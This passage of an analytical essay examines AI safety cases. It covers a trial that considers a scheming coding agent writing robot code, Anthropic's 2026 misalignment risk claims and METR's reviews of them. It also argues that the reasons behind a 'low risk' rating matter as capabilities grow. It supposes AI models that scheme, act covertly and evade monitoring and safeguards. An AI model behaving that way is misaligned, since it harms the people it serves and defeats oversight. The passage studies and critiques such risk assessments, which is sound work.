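An existing argument can also influence which hazard people choose to study. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (August 2026), which shares two authors with the April review, reuses DeepMind's safety case in a trial. In the trial, an imaginary company wants an AI coding agent to write code for its robots, which work alongside people. The researchers considered only harm from scheming, which they chose because DeepMind's safety case and the review of it already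 existed.

That was a reasonable way to test a method. A real company would have to start with the ways its robots could hurt someone, and an unintentional mistake in the agent's code would be near the top of the list. The trial did lead the researchers to withdraw the justification about oversight that they had taken from DeepMind. They also raised the challenge that taking the agent offline would not remove its code from robots already shipped to customers' factories.

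### Agreeing with Anthropic for a different reason

Anthropic's argument about misalignment raises a different problem, because outside reviewers largely accepted its conclusion. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) assesses, among other dangers, whether misalignment in the company's AI models might cause a catastrophe. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the report came out on 14 August and covers the period to 15 July. Anthropic rated the risk from misalignment as low, up from very low in February.

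The argument has eight main claims, which fall into four groups.

| Subject | Anthropic's claims |
|---|---|
| Capabilities | The models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities |
| Alignment | Known misalignment has a low expected harm; severe, pervasive misalignment that nobody has detected is very unlikely; undetected severe misalignment that appears only in some contexts has a low expected harm |
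| Safeguards | Mitigation of catastrophic harm is likely if the misalignment is known or appears only in some contexts, and somewhat likely if it is undetected and pervasive |
| Coverage | The analysis of threats is sufficient; the risk from misalignment that somebody engineered deliberately is low |

The claim that the threat analysis is sufficient is the kind of side-claim that the April reviewers could not find in DeepMind's safety case.

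METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, reviewed this part of the report in October (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*). The reviewers' best guess was that the risk was indeed low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They put less weight on Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Some examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

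They were also not confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk. This is a serious criticism even if the risk was low, because if Anthropic would probably have reached the same rating either way, the rating is weak evidence about the risk.

Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review as relatively lightweight and based it solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to veto publication or redact any part of the review. It made no redactions, and the reviewers say they changed none of their conclusions while Anthropic was reviewing the text.

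### Why the reason matters once capabilities grow

Suppose the robot cell handles foam blocks. The engineers argue that no flying part will injure anyone because springs hold the jaws shut. An inspector finds that the springs are too weak, but he correctly agrees that nobody will get hurt, because a foam block can't do much damage.

A year later the plant switches to steel parts. The springs haven't changed, so engineers who believe their own argument have no reason to revisit it. The inspector knows at once that his reason no longer holds. The reasons for a conclusion determine which changes should make people reconsider it, and anyone who records only "risk: low" loses that information.

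For an AI model, we can divide the risk into three factors. A catastrophe from misalignment requires the model to be capable of causing one, to be misaligned, and to get past the safeguards. The probability is therefore

P(capable) × P(misaligned, if capable) × P(safeguards fail, if both)

Imagine two developers whose models carry the same risk today.

| | Capable | Misaligned, if capable | Safeguards fail, if both | Risk today | Risk when the model is certainly capable |
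|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First developer | 1% | 20% | 50% | 0.1% | 10% |
| Second developer | 50% | 2% | 10% | 0.1% | 0.2% |

The figures are invented, but they show why two equally low ratings can call for different decisions. As capabilities grow, the first developer's risk increases a hundredfold, while the second's only doubles. This assumes that the other two factors stay the same, but they could get worse if more capable models are harder to evaluate and monitor.

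The comparison with foam is too favourable to AI developers in one respect, because a plant can decide to keep using foam, while developers are trying to make their models more capable. The April reviewers raised this concern about DeepMind's safety case. Situational awareness and planning make a product more useful, so the developer is working to remove the limits that its safety argument depends on. The reviewers recommended that the safety case state what observed behaviour would invalidate it.

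Limited capability can still be a good reason to believe a model is safe. If a model cannot cause a catastrophe, a developer can be confident that it won't without knowing its aims. As long as methods for checking those aims are imperfect, the developer may have no better reason to offer. But the developer has to keep showing that the model's capabilities are still limited, and the April review illustrates how difficult that is with tests alone. Anthropic acknowledges, as limitations of its argument, that its models' covert capabilities might be stronger than it believes and that relevant capabilities might change suddenly as models get larger.

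METR had agreed earlier, in its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), that the risk from Claude Opus 4 was low, partly because the model's capabilities were limited. When METR (2026) reviewed a similar report on Claude Opus 4.6, it agreed that the risk was very low, although it found some of the supporting claims weak. That conclusion relied partly on people having used the model for weeks without a major incident.

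A few weeks without incidents are reassuring if a dangerous model would probably cause smaller incidents before a catastrophe, but much less so if the catastrophe would be the first sign of danger. Suppose there is a 5% chance of a catastrophe in the first year, equally likely to fall in any week. After four weeks without one, the chance for the rest of the year is still about 4.6%. The developer also gets this evidence only after deploying the model, so it can't support the decision to deploy.

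In November METR published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which covers another section of the same Anthropic report, about AI models speeding up AI research. This time METR had extensive access to non-public Anthropic data. It again agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. This finding is about speeding up research rather than acting covertly, and crossing a warning threshold is not itself a catastrophe. But if covert capabilities grow in the same way, a future rating of "low" will have to depend on alignment training and safeguards, which contributed less to METR's agreement in October.
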